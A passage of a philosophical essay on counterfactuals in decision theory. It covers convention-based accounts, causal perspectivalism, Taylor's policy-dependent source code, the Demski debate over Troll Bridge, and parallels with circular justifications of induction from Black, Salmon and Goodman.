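In *Counterfactuals*, a post from the same year, he asks why people treat the smoking lesion differently from Newcomb's problem even when everyone with the lesion smokes and gets cancer, and nobody without it smokes or gets cancer. The payoffs have the same structure, since smoking and two-boxing both come with a small gain and a big loss. Yet people imagine that the prediction would change with the choice but the lesion would not.

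Leong's explanation is partly physical and partly linguistic. Physically, a brain is so tightly linked to its decisions that separating them would take something new, such as a chip that makes the final choice. The lesion affects the brain through hormones, and we can easily imagine the hormones never arriving. The linguistic part concerns what people count as the same problem. The predictor's role in the story is to predict, so if it fails, people feel that the story has changed. A lesion that has no effect on smoking still causes cancer, so people accept that the problem is the same.

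This is a plausible account of how people read the two problems, but it is a weak reason to smoke. If readers insisted that the lesion keep both its effects, the imagined smoker would have cancer and the advice would reverse, although nothing about lesions or cancer would have changed. Leong himself asks how a good decision could be just a matter of social convention and hints that the answer lies in Demski's comparison with probability. In a later discussion, he said he did not fully know how to reconcile the role of convention with the usefulness of counterfactuals for planning.

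The world limits which conventions are practical. According to the post *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?*, the person making a model mainly decides which counterfactuals it should support, but some sets of counterfactuals require much less information than others. For example, an engineer who keeps only a short summary of each component in a circuit can predict the voltages after many different changes. The engineer can also swap a resistor to check a prediction, whereas an agent that has taken one box can't go back and check what it would have got from taking two.

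### Supposing that the words meant something else

Philosophers of language have a more exact account of how convention can enter a counterfactual. In 2006, the International Astronomical Union began to require that a planet clear its orbital neighbourhood, and Pluto stopped counting as a planet. In *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, Kocurek and Jerzak imagine someone defending the decision by saying that if Pluto were a planet, Ceres, Eris and many other objects would be planets too. This is false if we keep the new definition and imagine Pluto in a different orbit, because moving Pluto would not clear the other objects' orbits. But it is true if we imagine a looser definition and leave the orbits as they are, and that is why the astronomers changed the definition. Kocurek and Jerzak call this second reading "counterconventional".

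They think logical counterfactuals work the same way. The Liar sentence says of itself that it is not true. It sounds false to say that if this sentence were both true and untrue, the moon would be made of green cheese. But if we add that "not" and "and" keep their classical meanings, the claim becomes hard to deny, because everything then follows from the contradiction. They conclude that a logical counterfactual has interesting content only when people reinterpret its logical words, so that the supposition no longer expresses a contradiction.

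In their formal theory, a sentence is true or false at a pair (w, c), where w is a possible world and c is a convention that assigns meanings to basic sentences and to logical words such as "not". "If A were so, B would be so" is true at (w, c) when B is true at all the closest pairs (v, d) at which A is true. The context of the conversation determines which pairs count as closest. If the convention has to stay fixed and classical, a contradiction is true at no pair, so any B follows from it. If the convention can vary, a contradiction may be true at some pairs, and B may be false at some of those.

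Kocurek and Jerzak hold that no convention is correct or incorrect, though some are better than others for a given purpose. A convention also limits the people who adopt it. A student who uses classical logic for a problem set doesn't get to choose which inferences are valid in it, and can be wrong about which ones are.

Their paper is about meaning rather than choice, so it is less help to an agent that has to act. The five-and-ten agent needs to know how much money it would get if its program returned 10. If it keeps the ordinary meanings, the supposition contradicts what it can prove, and every payoff follows from the contradiction. If it reinterprets the words, it is considering a case that counts as "returning 10" under some other convention, and it needs a reason to think that the payoff in that case is a guide to the money it would actually get. The theory lets the world and the convention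 vary together, so the closest case might be one where the agent gets $10. But something has to make that case the closest, and decision theorists were trying to explain what that is.

A convention can therefore settle what someone is asking. Once two people agree on whether "perfect predictor" covers choices the agent doesn't make, they will agree on whether taking both transparent boxes would have paid $11 or $1. They may still disagree about which figure the agent should use when it chooses. The agent's earnings depend on what the predictor did and which boxes the agent takes, and a convention affects those earnings only by affecting how the agent chooses. Comparing conventions by how well agents would do if they used them is itself counterfactual reasoning, a circularity that Leong accepts. Dong (2023), in *The Ontology of Causation*, proposes treating metaphysical questions about causation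 as practical questions about which causal framework to choose. This too requires a way to tell which framework would serve better.

### Causes as a deliberating agent sees them

People may be unable to change some of the ways causal thinking depends on them, even though they can change a definition. Price (2005) argues in *Causal Perspectivalism* that the difference between cause and effect depends on the viewpoint of someone deciding what to do. In *How do causes depend on us?*, Ismael (2015) sets out Price's main argument. When people consider an action, they hold the past fixed and let the future vary. This suits creatures that remember the past and have to infer the future, but they are in this position only because entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, increases in one direction of time in our part of the universe. If entropy increased in the other direction in some distant region,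 creatures there would remember what we call the future, hold it fixed when deliberating, and think that causes run from our future to our past. Price thinks their view would be as valid as ours.

In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists hold the contents of the boxes fixed as part of the past. According to Price, as Ismael reports his view, people hold the past fixed because they can learn very little about it from their decisions. But in Newcomb's problem, the agent can infer from its decision exactly what the predictor did. Someone who accepts Price's explanation would therefore need a further reason to hold the past fixed in this case.

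Ismael agrees with Price about where causal concepts come from, but denies that claims about causes are partly claims about ourselves. People use "cause" well without knowing that its direction depends on anything about them, whereas anyone who can use "near" knows that what counts as near depends on where the speaker is. When she described the time-reversed creatures to students and friends, some had no firm view, and the rest disagreed about whether causes really run backwards there or the creatures just use "cause" differently.

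Ismael prefers to compare causation with simultaneity in the theory of relativity. Two events are simultaneous only relative to a state of motion, but once we specify that state, it is a fact that they are or are not simultaneous. For causes, we have to specify which variables in a model vary freely from outside and which depend on the others. Relative to that choice, causal claims have objective truth conditions that don't mention human beings. People usually let the earlier variables vary freely because that is useful for guiding action. In *Pragmatist Realism about Causation*, DeWitt (2026) argues that Price's argument rests on an unacceptable premise. He thinks that human concerns help us identify causes but that the causal relation itself is objective. He also thinks Ismael's view is consistent with this.

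On Ismael's account, people have some freedom to choose which causal question they ask, but they can't choose its answer. This is a good defence of the objectivity of causal claims, but it doesn't settle whether an agent in Newcomb's problem should let only its act vary or let the output of its decision function vary too.

Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, describes his project as "philosophical anthropology", which explains why creatures like us came to think in causal terms. Critics had objected that his account is circular, because acting is itself a kind of causing. He replies that a theorist may describe people's behaviour in causal terms as long as the people didn't need those terms to start talking about causes. Similarly, early humans could learn to grunt "red" at a tomato without having a concept of seeing red. This is a reasonable answer for someone explaining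 the origin of a concept, but an agent that has to choose is in the position of the people, not the theorist.

### Options that exist only until the agent knows

Price describes a standpoint that all humans share, but in Taylor's *counterfactual nonrealism* the standpoint belongs to one agent at one time. On this view, there are only the actions the agent takes and the observations it gets, and there is no fact about what would have happened if it had acted differently. While choosing, the agent does not know what it will do, so several actions are possible as far as it can tell. It works out what must follow if it takes each one, and picks the one that guarantees the highest expected utility.

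The agent is using ordinary conditionals here, which Taylor distinguishes from counterfactuals with a pair of sentences that also appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The ordinary conditional "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed Kennedy. The counterfactual "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false as far as we know. A nonrealist agent needs only ordinary conditionals, so it never has to imagine a world in which its program returns something it doesn't return.

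But if the agent becomes certain of its action before it acts, it is vulnerable to the spurious reasoning of the five-and-ten problem. Taylor thinks nonrealists probably need the chicken rule to prevent this, and she concedes that agents with that rule have trouble with Troll Bridge.

Her main complaint is that nonrealism makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice. Suppose an agent took the $5, and an observer with more computing power has worked out from the agent's code that it was bound to. For the observer, any conditional that begins "if the agent took the $10" is true, whatever payoff it names. Such conditionals don't help the observer judge whether the agent chose badly, and they won't help the agent either once it has had longer to think. One reader replied that this relativism is not serious, because whoever knows more is more right. But an observer who knows everything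 relevant sees only one possible action, and has nothing to compare it with.

### If I had acted differently, I would have had different code

Taylor therefore came to prefer a view she calls *policy-dependent source code*. A policy is a function from everything an agent might observe to what it would do, and a given program can implement only one policy. Take the robot that reads its code, finds that it is program A, and does X. If it had done Y, its policy would have been different, so it would have had some other program, B, and would have read B when it looked at its code. The robot should imagine this world, which contains no contradiction, rather than one in which A returns Y. Taylor remains a realist about counterfactuals like this one and rejects only logical counterfactuals.

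The view also deals with the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. The proof depends on program A returning a particular action. When the agent supposes a different action, it also supposes that it is not program A, so the proof doesn't apply to that case and the agent doesn't need the chicken rule.

In exchange, Taylor gives up the assumption that what an agent observes depends only on its earlier actions. If the robot had done Y, its programmers would have written B, and something must have led them to write it, and so on back to different random events, initial conditions or laws of physics. She also admits that her theory does not determine which program B would be, though she thinks this makes no difference in most decision problems. One reader suggested a program exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepts this as one version of her view, but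 notes that inserting a special case is a "stupid" way to end up crossing a bridge, and that a troll could punish it.

Demski objected that the proposal seems only to push the inconsistency further back. An agent no longer has to imagine its code conflicting with its action, but it may have to imagine its code conflicting with the process by which programmers wrote it. He was more worried that a fully consistent alternative world could be so unlike the real one that its payoffs would be no guide to what to do. Suppose an agent repeatedly faces the five-and-ten problem, where going left pays 10 and going right pays 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having a program that goes right despite this experience. Perhaps such programs mostly exist in strange universes, where going right is likely to pay 100.

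He then sketched how this could stop the agent from ever learning to go left reliably. For each number N, consider a program with a built-in exception that makes it go right if, after at least N turns, it has gone right at most 1/N of the time. Suppose the worlds that produce such programs vary widely in their rewards, and about one in ten is much better than the real world could be. Then by around N = 10, one of these programs will be in a very attractive world. That program would go right whenever its share of right turns fell to a tenth. When the agent's own share falls that low, going left would prove that it is not that program, so it goes right until its share is above a tenth again. It never goes left more than 90 per cent of the time, and it loses about half a dollar per turn on average. Demski admitted that he was "playing fast and loose" with how such an agent would reason, since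 Taylor had not specified a decision procedure.

Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals have the same problem in a worse form. Suppose an agent thinks it is maximising a utility function that favours going left, but it goes right. Then either going right maximises that function after all, or the agent is maximising a different function, or it isn't a maximiser. Using logical counterfactuals means imagining that going right maximises the function, which Taylor considers the strangest of these possibilities. It is much easier to imagine that the agent was wrong about what kind of agent it is.

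This is a fair point about which world is easier to imagine, but Demski's objection was about whether imagining that world leads to good choices. Taylor granted that her alternative worlds might be problematically strange. She compared the case to the smoking lesion, because unusual choices would be evidence that an unusual process had produced the agent. She expected her theory to have a lot in common with evidential decision theory. Demski found her approach more plausible after this exchange, but still expected it to fail in his example, where the agent goes right because that would be good news about its world, and gets 5.

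## The objection that the problem has only been moved

Demski objected to Taylor's view because an agent's imagined worlds could be a poor guide to the real one. In an exchange under *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, a critic made a similar complaint about Demski's own theory. Demski thought little was left except the mathematics, but the critic thought much more was missing because Demski had listed properties that good counterfactuals should have without explaining how an agent would arrive at them.

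The critic's complaints, together with one from Leong, add up to this argument:

1. The axioms of the subjective theory are so weak that an agent may hold almost any counterfactual about an option it does not take.
2. What the agent does in a hard case therefore depends on its prior and on how it learns.
3. Nobody can choose a good prior or a good way of learning without knowing which counterfactuals are good.
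4. So anyone who uses the theory still has to find out which counterfactuals are good, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

### How much the axiom rules out

Demski agrees that the permissive axiom is weak and considers this an advantage. Leong doubted that it had much content. In a separate discussion, Demski said the basic constraint on counterfactuals is roughly that if you suppose the action you actually took, you should get the outcome that actually happened. Leong replied that he could think of one definition that made this nearly trivial and another that made it essentially circular.

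He didn't spell out the two definitions, but they might be the following. The constraint may mean only that if you do B, and it is true that A would happen if you did B, then A happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* gives the example of George, who would face years in prison if he were caught. If he is in fact caught, he will face years in prison. Most theorists accept this inference for simple counterfactuals. On the possible-worlds account, it amounts to assuming that no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. Alternatively, the constraint may mean that an agent's counterfactuals must match what its action *brought about*, but a theory of counterfactuals is supposed to explain that notion.

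Under the nearly trivial version, an agent can still be proved wrong about the option it takes. But this version can't settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem, because the physical and logical counterfactuals differ only about what would happen if the agent took the other option.

Demski conceded something close to this. He called his theory of counterfactuals "pretty boring" and said that it does not directly solve problems and that people should "look elsewhere for the interesting stuff". For an agent that has to choose, "elsewhere" means its prior and how it learns. In the 2021 post, he considers situations where learning is impossible but a permissive agent can still do well if its prior happens to be right, which he calls winning "the correct-belief lottery". His restricted version would leave less to the prior, but nobody has yet written down the extra constraints. As the theory stands,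 the critic is right that weak axioms leave the hard cases to the prior and the learning rule.

### A troll that reacts to the counterfactuals

Demski avoided the original Troll Bridge proof by separating an agent's counterfactuals from what the agent can prove in arithmetic. The critic replied with a different troll. Let X be whatever system supplies the agent's counterfactuals. The agent takes the option with the best payoff that X can prove, and the new troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and X is inconsistent.

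The old proof now works inside X. Let Q be the counterfactual "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". If X proves Q and the agent crosses, X must also have proved that crossing yields 10 or 0, so X is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. So if X proves Q, Q is true. If this reasoning can be formalized in X, Löb's theorem applies as before, and the agent doesn't cross.

Demski had hoped to block every such argument by denying that a proof of an ordinary conditional forces the agent to accept the matching counterfactual. This doesn't help against the new proof, which uses counterfactual conditionals throughout. He answered that the new proof fails if X is extremely weak, and that he had always planned for X to be weak. The proof works only if X supports analysing the agent's code, reasoning about X's own proofs, and drawing the usual conclusions from suppositions. A set of beliefs that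 obeys little more than the permissive axiom need not support any of this.

The critic thought the trouble would return anyway. It seemed reasonable to the critic that counterfactual worlds should contain whatever the agent can work out from what is true in them. Even a system that doesn't use proofs might come to do something much like logic. It would then have a property much like inconsistency, and a troll could react to that. Demski called this "a serious concern". His example was a version of logical induction with no logic built in, which doesn't seem to have a problem with Troll Bridge but would have one if it came to believe strongly in something like Peano arithmetic. He thought the wrong prior could make his own proposal vulnerable too.

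The critic also asked why an agent would need two systems. If X avoids the proof because it lacks some rule that arithmetic has, the agent could use the weaker logic for everything. Demski keeps them apart because he wants the agent to respect logic in most of its thinking and only to reduce the influence of logic on its choices. As a result, the agent may act against something it has proved. Another reader suggested that ignoring conclusive evidence might itself count as a bad reason to cross, so the troll would blow up the bridge after all. Demski replied that ignoring such proofs was "precisely the sacrifice" he was making to solve the problem.

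So a weak enough X does protect the agent from the proof, but it doesn't require the agent to cross. Demski said he was "making the definition of rational agent broad enough that crossing is permissible", not blocking such problems. To show that refusing to cross is irrational, he would have to specify an X inconsistent with Peano arithmetic, and he had no proposal for one.

### Can anyone find the mistake?

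If the theory merely permits crossing, something else has to lead agents to cross. Demski hoped that experience would do so, given a suitable prior. The critic saw no reason to think such a "right" prior exists, and argued that a good method of learning counterfactuals would have to teach an agent the inferences that people consider good. But people can't find a bad inference in the Troll Bridge proof, and a lack of data doesn't seem to be the reason. An agent that learned to reason well would therefore accept the proof and refuse to cross. If people could find a bad inference, they could tell the agent how to think about the bridge, and it wouldn't need to learn this from experience.

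The logic of the original proof seems sound. One reader suspected a paradox, because the proof supposes something that can't be true if arithmetic is consistent. Demski answered that logic allows any supposition. A ban on suppositions that contradict earlier ones would rule out even the ordinary proof that A implies not-not-A, which supposes A, then not-A, and derives a contradiction.

The same reader tried to show that this kind of proof could establish anything, including "if the agent crosses, 1 = 2". But the attempt shows only that "if the agent crosses, arithmetic *proves* that 1 = 2", which is not enough for Löb's theorem. The real proof doesn't have this gap, because the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent. So if crossing implies that arithmetic proves 1 = 2, it also implies that the bridge blows up.

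Demski thinks the mistake comes at the end, when the agent goes from "if I cross, I get −10" to giving crossing a low value. He suspects that the agent wrongly infers "A would certainly not happen if B did" from "A and B are not both true". The critic thought this only restated his proposal to act on counterfactuals instead of ordinary conditionals. Demski's diagnosis does identify a plausible error in the original problem, and it also explains the five-and-ten agent's error. But it doesn't identify an error in the revised problem, where someone would have to say which rule of inference X should lack.

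Demski also pointed out that some decision theories do cross the bridge. Ordinary causal decision theory does, and so does timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, when given a suitable graph of logical causes. He asked whether the critic thought these theories were all wrong. The critic replied that a causal theory is only as good as its method of generating counterfactuals. An agent that gets its counterfactuals from occasional experiments will miss important logical connections. Timeless decision theory has no such method. Some graph gives the intuitively right answer, but nobody knows how to find it formally. Yudkowsky and Soares note that their agents don't need to evaluate every logical counterfactual, only questions such as how a predictor's prediction would change if the agent's function had a different output. This may make the missing method easier to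 find, but they don't supply one.

Demski complained that the critic was being inconsistent. The critic had worried that a learning agent might learn logic and then fail at the bridge, which sounded like a request for an explicit safeguard. Now the critic seemed to find one too restrictive. The critic answered that a safeguard would be great, but that it would make Demski's learning-based approach unnecessary.

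This answer is consistent, but the critic's argument claims too much. An agent that never made the bad inference would still have to learn what lies across the bridge and how trolls behave. An agent can also stop reasoning badly without finding the error, because bad results can lead it to drop the reasoning. Demski told another commenter that agents which learn from rewards might handle Troll Bridge perfectly well by eventually discarding any hypothesis that fails at it, but that nobody would gain any insight into the correct reasoning.

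This kind of learning works only while the agent keeps crossing. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein thought that a better theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty might shed light on logical counterfactuals. Logical induction is such a theory, but according to Demski, an agent using it still stops crossing once it finds the proof. It then gets no more rewards from crossing that could change its mind.

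### An optimist and a pessimist at the bridge

Demski gave a simple example of a prior that works. An agent starts out strongly believing that crossing yields 10 and staying yields 0. It chooses by its counterfactuals, so the proof doesn't stop it from crossing. Each time it crosses, it gets 10 and becomes more confident. Demski didn't think such an agent would be deluded about the world, and he thought it natural to look for agents that reliably learn the same thing from repeated crossings.

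The critic compared this optimist with a pessimist that starts out believing that crossing yields −10. The pessimist is sure of this, so it never crosses and doesn't weigh the value of an experiment against the risk. According to the critic, the pessimist is right, because the bridge would blow up if it crossed.

Nothing in Demski's theory favours the optimist. The pessimist can't violate the permissive axiom, because the axiom applies only to options that an agent takes. Its conditional expectation for crossing can also be −10, so a bookmaker has no gap to exploit and the pessimist has no disagreement to investigate out of curiosity. Demski says that the expectations of an agent that has crossed many times should come to match its record, but the pessimist has never crossed. It therefore passes every test Demski has stated, even though the optimist earns 10 at every bridge and the pessimist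 earns nothing.

Demski had already accepted a similar result in his post. He imagined agents that learn only from rewards, and a troll that blows up the bridge whenever an agent crosses as an experiment. An agent that initially expects crossing to go well will keep crossing safely, but one that expects it to go badly could cross only as an experiment, which the troll would punish. Demski calls this unfortunate but considers it less serious than the real Troll Bridge, where the agent refuses whatever its prior. He adds that a troll could punish everyone who has no history of successful crossings. Then no agent could ever gain by crossing, and refusing would no longer seem crazy.

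Whether the pessimist is right depends on which troll it faces. The troll that punishes experiments would blow up the bridge if the pessimist crossed to see what happened. The original troll would do so only if arithmetic were inconsistent. The natural judgment is that the pessimist is wrong about the original troll, because crossing would make no difference to arithmetic and the bridge would hold. That judgment is about what would happen if the pessimist did something it never does, so anyone who makes it already has an opinion about which counterfactual is correct, and they didn't get that opinion from the subjective theory.

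Demski and the critic even seem to agree about what a sensible agent would do. The critic wanted the decision to depend only on what the agent otherwise thinks about the consistency of arithmetic, and Demski says that refusing because of serious doubts about consistency would be reasonable. If the agent gives consistency a probability of r, crossing is worth

10r − 10(1 − r) = 20r − 10,

so the agent should cross whenever r is above one half. At r = 0.99, crossing is worth 9.8. Neither the optimist nor the pessimist does this calculation.

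The critic admitted that if Demski only wanted to show that crossing can be rational, the optimist does show this. But the optimist succeeds because its designer ignored the description of the problem and put the right conclusion into its prior. As Demski and Garrabrant had noted in 2019, people outside a decision problem can look for an agent that does well when placed in it, but the agent itself can't solve the problem this way.

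### Does choosing a prior require the right counterfactuals?

Demski can still appeal to his comparison with probability theory. If a theory had to supply the right prior to count as progress, probability theory wouldn't count as progress either.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people with different opinions about rain see the same weather. Unless they are very stubborn, their forecasts will tend to converge as they see more of it, so a bad prior about rain usually does only temporary harm. The optimist and the pessimist see different things because their priors lead them to act differently. The optimist crosses the bridge and keeps learning that it holds, while the pessimist doesn't cross and so learns nothing about crossing. A bad prior about an option can therefore stop an agent from ever getting the evidence that would correct it.

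This doesn't prove that a designer must know the right counterfactuals in advance. If someone proved that agents with a wide range of priors all end up choosing well, perhaps because they are curious enough to try each option that might be good, the designer would need to know only that the agent's prior was in that range. Demski hoped for such a result but didn't have one. Someone might also find a theory that picks out particular counterfactuals. A later commenter under his post reported one under which an agent crosses Troll Bridge and avoids the Dutch book, though it was not yet fully formalised and included no account of learning. Such a theory would help decision theory by answering the old question directly, but it wouldn't support the view that the question has no single answer.

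The objection is therefore right that nobody has yet shown how to choose a good prior without first knowing which counterfactuals are good, but it goes too far in claiming that nobody *could*. If Demski's programme worked, he would not need to find the correct counterfactual for every decision. But he would still need a learning method that gets agents like the pessimist to cross the bridge when it is safe, and calling the bridge safe for an agent that never crosses it is itself a counterfactual judgement.

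## Is the circle harmless, as it is said to be for induction?

Leong (2021), in *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, accepts that people can judge counterfactuals only with the help of other counterfactuals, but doesn't conclude that they should stop using them. Induction, the practice of expecting unobserved cases to be like observed ones, seems to depend on itself in much the same way, and hardly anyone gives it up. The strength of this comparison depends on how alike the two cases are, and philosophers have studied induction closely.

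### Why people avoid crazy counterfactuals

Leong asks why people don't use crazy counterfactuals. He could have believed that the world would explode if he published his post, or he could have filled in the future with random events. He doesn't think taste is what stops people. They want their counterfactuals to be useful, and they expect an agent with crazy ones to do badly. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

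1. People avoid crazy counterfactuals because they expect agents that use them to do worse than agents that use sane ones.
2. To say that one agent does worse than another is to compare how they would do in various possible worlds. Looking at one world isn't enough, because there would be nothing to compare it with.
3. So the comparison depends on which worlds count as possible.
4. But that is what a theory of counterfactuals was supposed to tell us.

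Choosing the possible worlds by their results is circular too, because judging the results involves comparing possible worlds. Nobody would base a decision theory on a set that contained only the actual world and a world of unicorns and golden fountains, because an agent that used this set would do badly, but that judgment also depends on such a comparison. Leong concludes that an agent that starts with a set W of possible worlds will judge that agents who use W choose well and that agents who use a different set choose badly, unless the difference doesn't affect their choices. He thinks this is closely similar to Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that there may be no neutral measure of how well decision theories perform.

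Newcomb's problem shows how two agents can each approve of their own set of possible worlds. One agent counts only two worlds as possible, one where it takes one box and gets $10 and one where it takes both and gets $1. It concludes that agents that reason as it does earn $9 more than two-boxers. Another agent holds the contents of the big box fixed, so it counts all four combinations of choice and contents as possible. It concludes that a two-boxer gets $1 more than a one-boxer would have got from the same boxes. It knows that one-boxers leave with more money, but it attributes this to what the predictor gave them, not to how they chose.

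A commenter called TAG objected that an agent has no reason to rate its own judgment so highly, since an agent who knows more will have better ideas about what is possible, and people routinely defer to experts on such matters. The objection holds for ordinary ignorance, such as not knowing what load a bridge can bear. But the two agents in Newcomb's problem know the same facts, and there is no expert both would trust to say which worlds to consider.

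TAG also proposed a simple test for craziness that doesn't depend on performance. A counterfactual is crazy for an agent if it contradicts what the agent already knows. Another commenter thought the problem with Leong's unicorn set was the worlds it left out, and Leong agreed that it makes no sense to include some worlds without others. Both suggestions are sensible, but they conflict in Newcomb's problem, because consistency with what the agent knows about the predictor favours the set of two worlds, while completeness favours the set of four. TAG's test also leaves an agent that knows its own code with only one option. TAG replied that such an agent can pretend to know less by using a simplified model. This is close to Leong's earlier proposal that the five-and-ten agent forget something, and it has the same gap, because someone must decide what to leave out.

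### Using counterfactuals and understanding them

Leong also makes a stronger claim, that people can't explain what counterfactuals are without using them. In 2022 he offered $1,000 for the best post about the idea that counterfactuals make sense only from within a counterfactual perspective. Some readers replied that Judea Pearl's causal graphs already explain counterfactuals without a circle. The prize went to tailcalled, who argued in *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* (2022) that people make counterfactuals up but that causation is real.

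Leong knew that someone might accept the claim about justification and reject the one about meaning. He answered that a machine could manipulate the right symbols without a concept of counterfactuals, but nobody could understand what it was doing without one. He said we need phrases like "if given this string, do that" even to describe the machine. This argument is weak because that instruction is an ordinary conditional. Someone can follow it without considering what would have happened if they had received a different string.

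Leong also argues that it would be hard to do without counterfactuals. Physicists imagine frictionless balls, mathematicians suppose things that may be false, and philosophers run thought experiments. He infers that counterfactuals, or something very like them, are a basic part of thinking.

Oesterheld replied that these are different activities. When people discuss what would have happened if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, they rely on a loose shared understanding, much as they do with the word "chair". The convention helps them communicate, but it isn't a method for making decisions. Oesterheld, who favours evidential decision theory, is happy to talk about Kennedy in the usual way without ranking his own options by such counterfactuals. He added that mathematicians mostly suppose false things in order to refute them. Leong agreed with almost all of this, but he still thinks the various uses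 come from the same intuitions, perhaps from an inner simulator that can represent unreal situations.

If Oesterheld is right, Leong's examples give little support to decision counterfactuals. Even if nobody can think without supposing false things, that doesn't entitle a two-boxer to any particular belief about what taking one box would have paid.

### Reasoning with the mind one has

Leong defends circular reasoning by citing Yudkowsky's *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). Yudkowsky asks why he should expect the future to be like the past, and he admits that the rules of probability don't justify this expectation. Suppose someone draws three red balls and six white ones from an urn. If they started out thinking every proportion of red was equally likely, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If they were sure the urn began with ten red balls and ten white ones, the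 chance is 7/11, because seven of the remaining eleven are red. Yudkowsky also imagines minds that expect whatever has happened most often to be least likely to happen again. They give "it's never worked for us before" as their reason for keeping a rule that always fails.

He doesn't think anyone can refute such minds from a neutral starting point, because there isn't one. But people can examine their own ways of thinking, using the best thinking they have, and change whatever looks wrong. He contrasts this with declaring some assumption beyond question.

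Yudkowsky denies that this justifies every circle. A sheet of paper might say "Everything on this sheet is true" and "A helium atom weighs 20 grams." Anyone who believes the first sentence will believe the second, but there is no plausible account of how the paper could have come to match the facts. There is such an account for trust in past experience, because natural selection would soon have eliminated creatures that consistently expected the opposite of what usually happened.

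TAG objected that nobody accepts "you owe me £1000 because you owe me £1000". Demski accepts Yudkowsky's answer, but in a comment on Worley's *The Problem of the Criterion* (2021), he says that most readers won't learn from Yudkowsky's essay how to tell a bad circular argument from an acceptable one, because the essay mainly defends particular examples.

The helium case does suggest testing a belief by asking how it could have come to match the facts, though. Everyday counterfactuals pass this test, because animals that misjudged what would happen if they jumped off a cliff left fewer descendants. Leong himself says that evolution grounded our idea of counterfactuals in reality. But our ancestors never met perfect predictors, or bridges that explode if arithmetic is inconsistent, so evolution gives us little reason to trust our instincts in the cases that divide decision theorists.

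Leong compares his view with Immanuel Kant's. Kant held that the mind imposes forms such as space, time and causation on whatever it experiences, so we can know some things about the world before observing it. Leong agrees that the idea of possibility is part of the frame through which people see the world. But he wants to be able to revise the frame, because Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to give up claims that Kant thought nobody could learn were false. Being able to revise the frame is an improvement only if something could show that it needs revising. Physicists had measurements that one theory predicted better than another. It is less obvious what evidence could show that we should revise our claims about options that nobody takes.

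### Black's self-supporting argument

The modern debate about induction starts from an argument David Hume published in 1739. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, almost nobody before the twentieth century thought he had raised a sceptical problem about induction. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs the argument as a dilemma. Bread has always nourished us, and we infer that the next loaf will too. This seems to assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. We can't prove the assumption by pure reasoning, because we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change. And if we argue that nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform so far, we rely on the assumption we are trying to support.

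Max Black thought that an argument of the last sort could still be respectable. Salmon (1957) describes Black's proposal in *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?* It starts from the rule that if most observed As have been B, in a wide variety of conditions, then the next A will probably be B. This rule has worked in most of the cases where people have used it so, by the same rule, it will probably work next time. The premises don't include the claim that the rule is reliable, so Black denied that the argument assumes its conclusion. Philosophers now call an argument *rule-circular* if it uses a rule to support that same rule without listing the rule's reliability as a premise. Black added that a string of successes must count in the rule's favour, because a string of failures would have counted against it.

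Salmon replies with a rule of counter-induction, on which the next A will probably be B if most observed As have *not* been B. People who use this rule will find that it has usually failed, so by the rule itself it will probably succeed next time. This argument has the same form as Black's, but the two rules nearly always give opposite predictions, and neither argument shows which rule is better. Salmon says Black is wrong to treat past successes as evidence *for* his rule, since a sceptic might take them to show that the rule has been lucky and will soon fail.

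Leong's agents are like these two reasoners. Each compares ways of choosing using its own possible worlds, and each finds its own way best. Salmon's objection applies to them because someone who doesn't yet know which worlds to count as possible learns nothing from the fact that users of W approve of W.

Henderson reports several replies on Black's side, but none of them gives a way to choose between two such agents. David Papineau concedes that a rule-circular argument can't persuade a counter-inductivist or a sceptic, and says that it isn't supposed to do very much. He values it as a check that people's beliefs about induction fit together. Marc Lange describes the view that nothing more basic can justify a fundamental form of reasoning, so the most we can ask is that it support itself. Even deduction is in this position, since nobody can use logic to convince a person who accepts "P" and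 "if P then Q" but refuses to conclude Q. Others, including James Van Cleve, hold that a reliable rule can give people justified beliefs even if they can't show that it is reliable. For counterfactuals, that means an agent is justified if its counterfactuals happen to be good, but this doesn't help anyone find out whether they are.

### Goodman's two circles

Nelson Goodman defended the circle differently in 1955. He thought that people justify particular inferences by showing that they follow accepted rules, and justify the rules by showing that they fit the inferences people accept. People change a rule if it leads to an inference they can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they won't give up. Once the rules and inferences agree, he thought, neither needs further justification.

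Decision theorists already do something like this. Everyone agrees that the five-and-ten agent should take the $10, so theorists reject any account of counterfactuals on which it takes the $5. The method works less well for Newcomb's problem, because people disagree about the verdict as well as the rule. One person can bring their rules and verdicts into agreement by two-boxing everywhere, and another by one-boxing everywhere, and Goodman's method gives neither a reason to change their view.

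Goodman also treated counterfactuals and induction as a single problem. We believe that a dry match would have lit if someone had struck it, because we think a law connects striking with lighting. An accidental truth doesn't support claims like this. Even if every coin in my pocket is silver, a penny wouldn't have been silver if I had put it there. Goodman thought that the generalisations that support counterfactuals are also the ones that gain support from their instances, so a theory that picked them out would serve for both counterfactuals and induction.

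Goodman's "grue" example shows how hard it is to pick them out. Call something grue if someone observes it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald seen before that date is both green and grue. The same evidence therefore fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", though the second implies that emeralds first seen later are blue. Goodman's solution appealed to which words people had used in past predictions, so his account of induction also relies partly on custom.

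Goodman found a further circle that belongs to counterfactuals alone. To conclude that the match would have lit if struck, we have to assume that it would still have been dry. But we could instead reason that, since the match didn't light, it would have been wet if someone had struck it. The natural reply is that striking a match doesn't make it wet, so it would have stayed dry. That is another counterfactual, and justifying it the same way requires yet another. Goodman saw no way out of this. Newcomb's problem raises the same difficulty more sharply, since the dispute is about whether the contents of the big box would have stayed the same.

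### Feedback on options nobody takes

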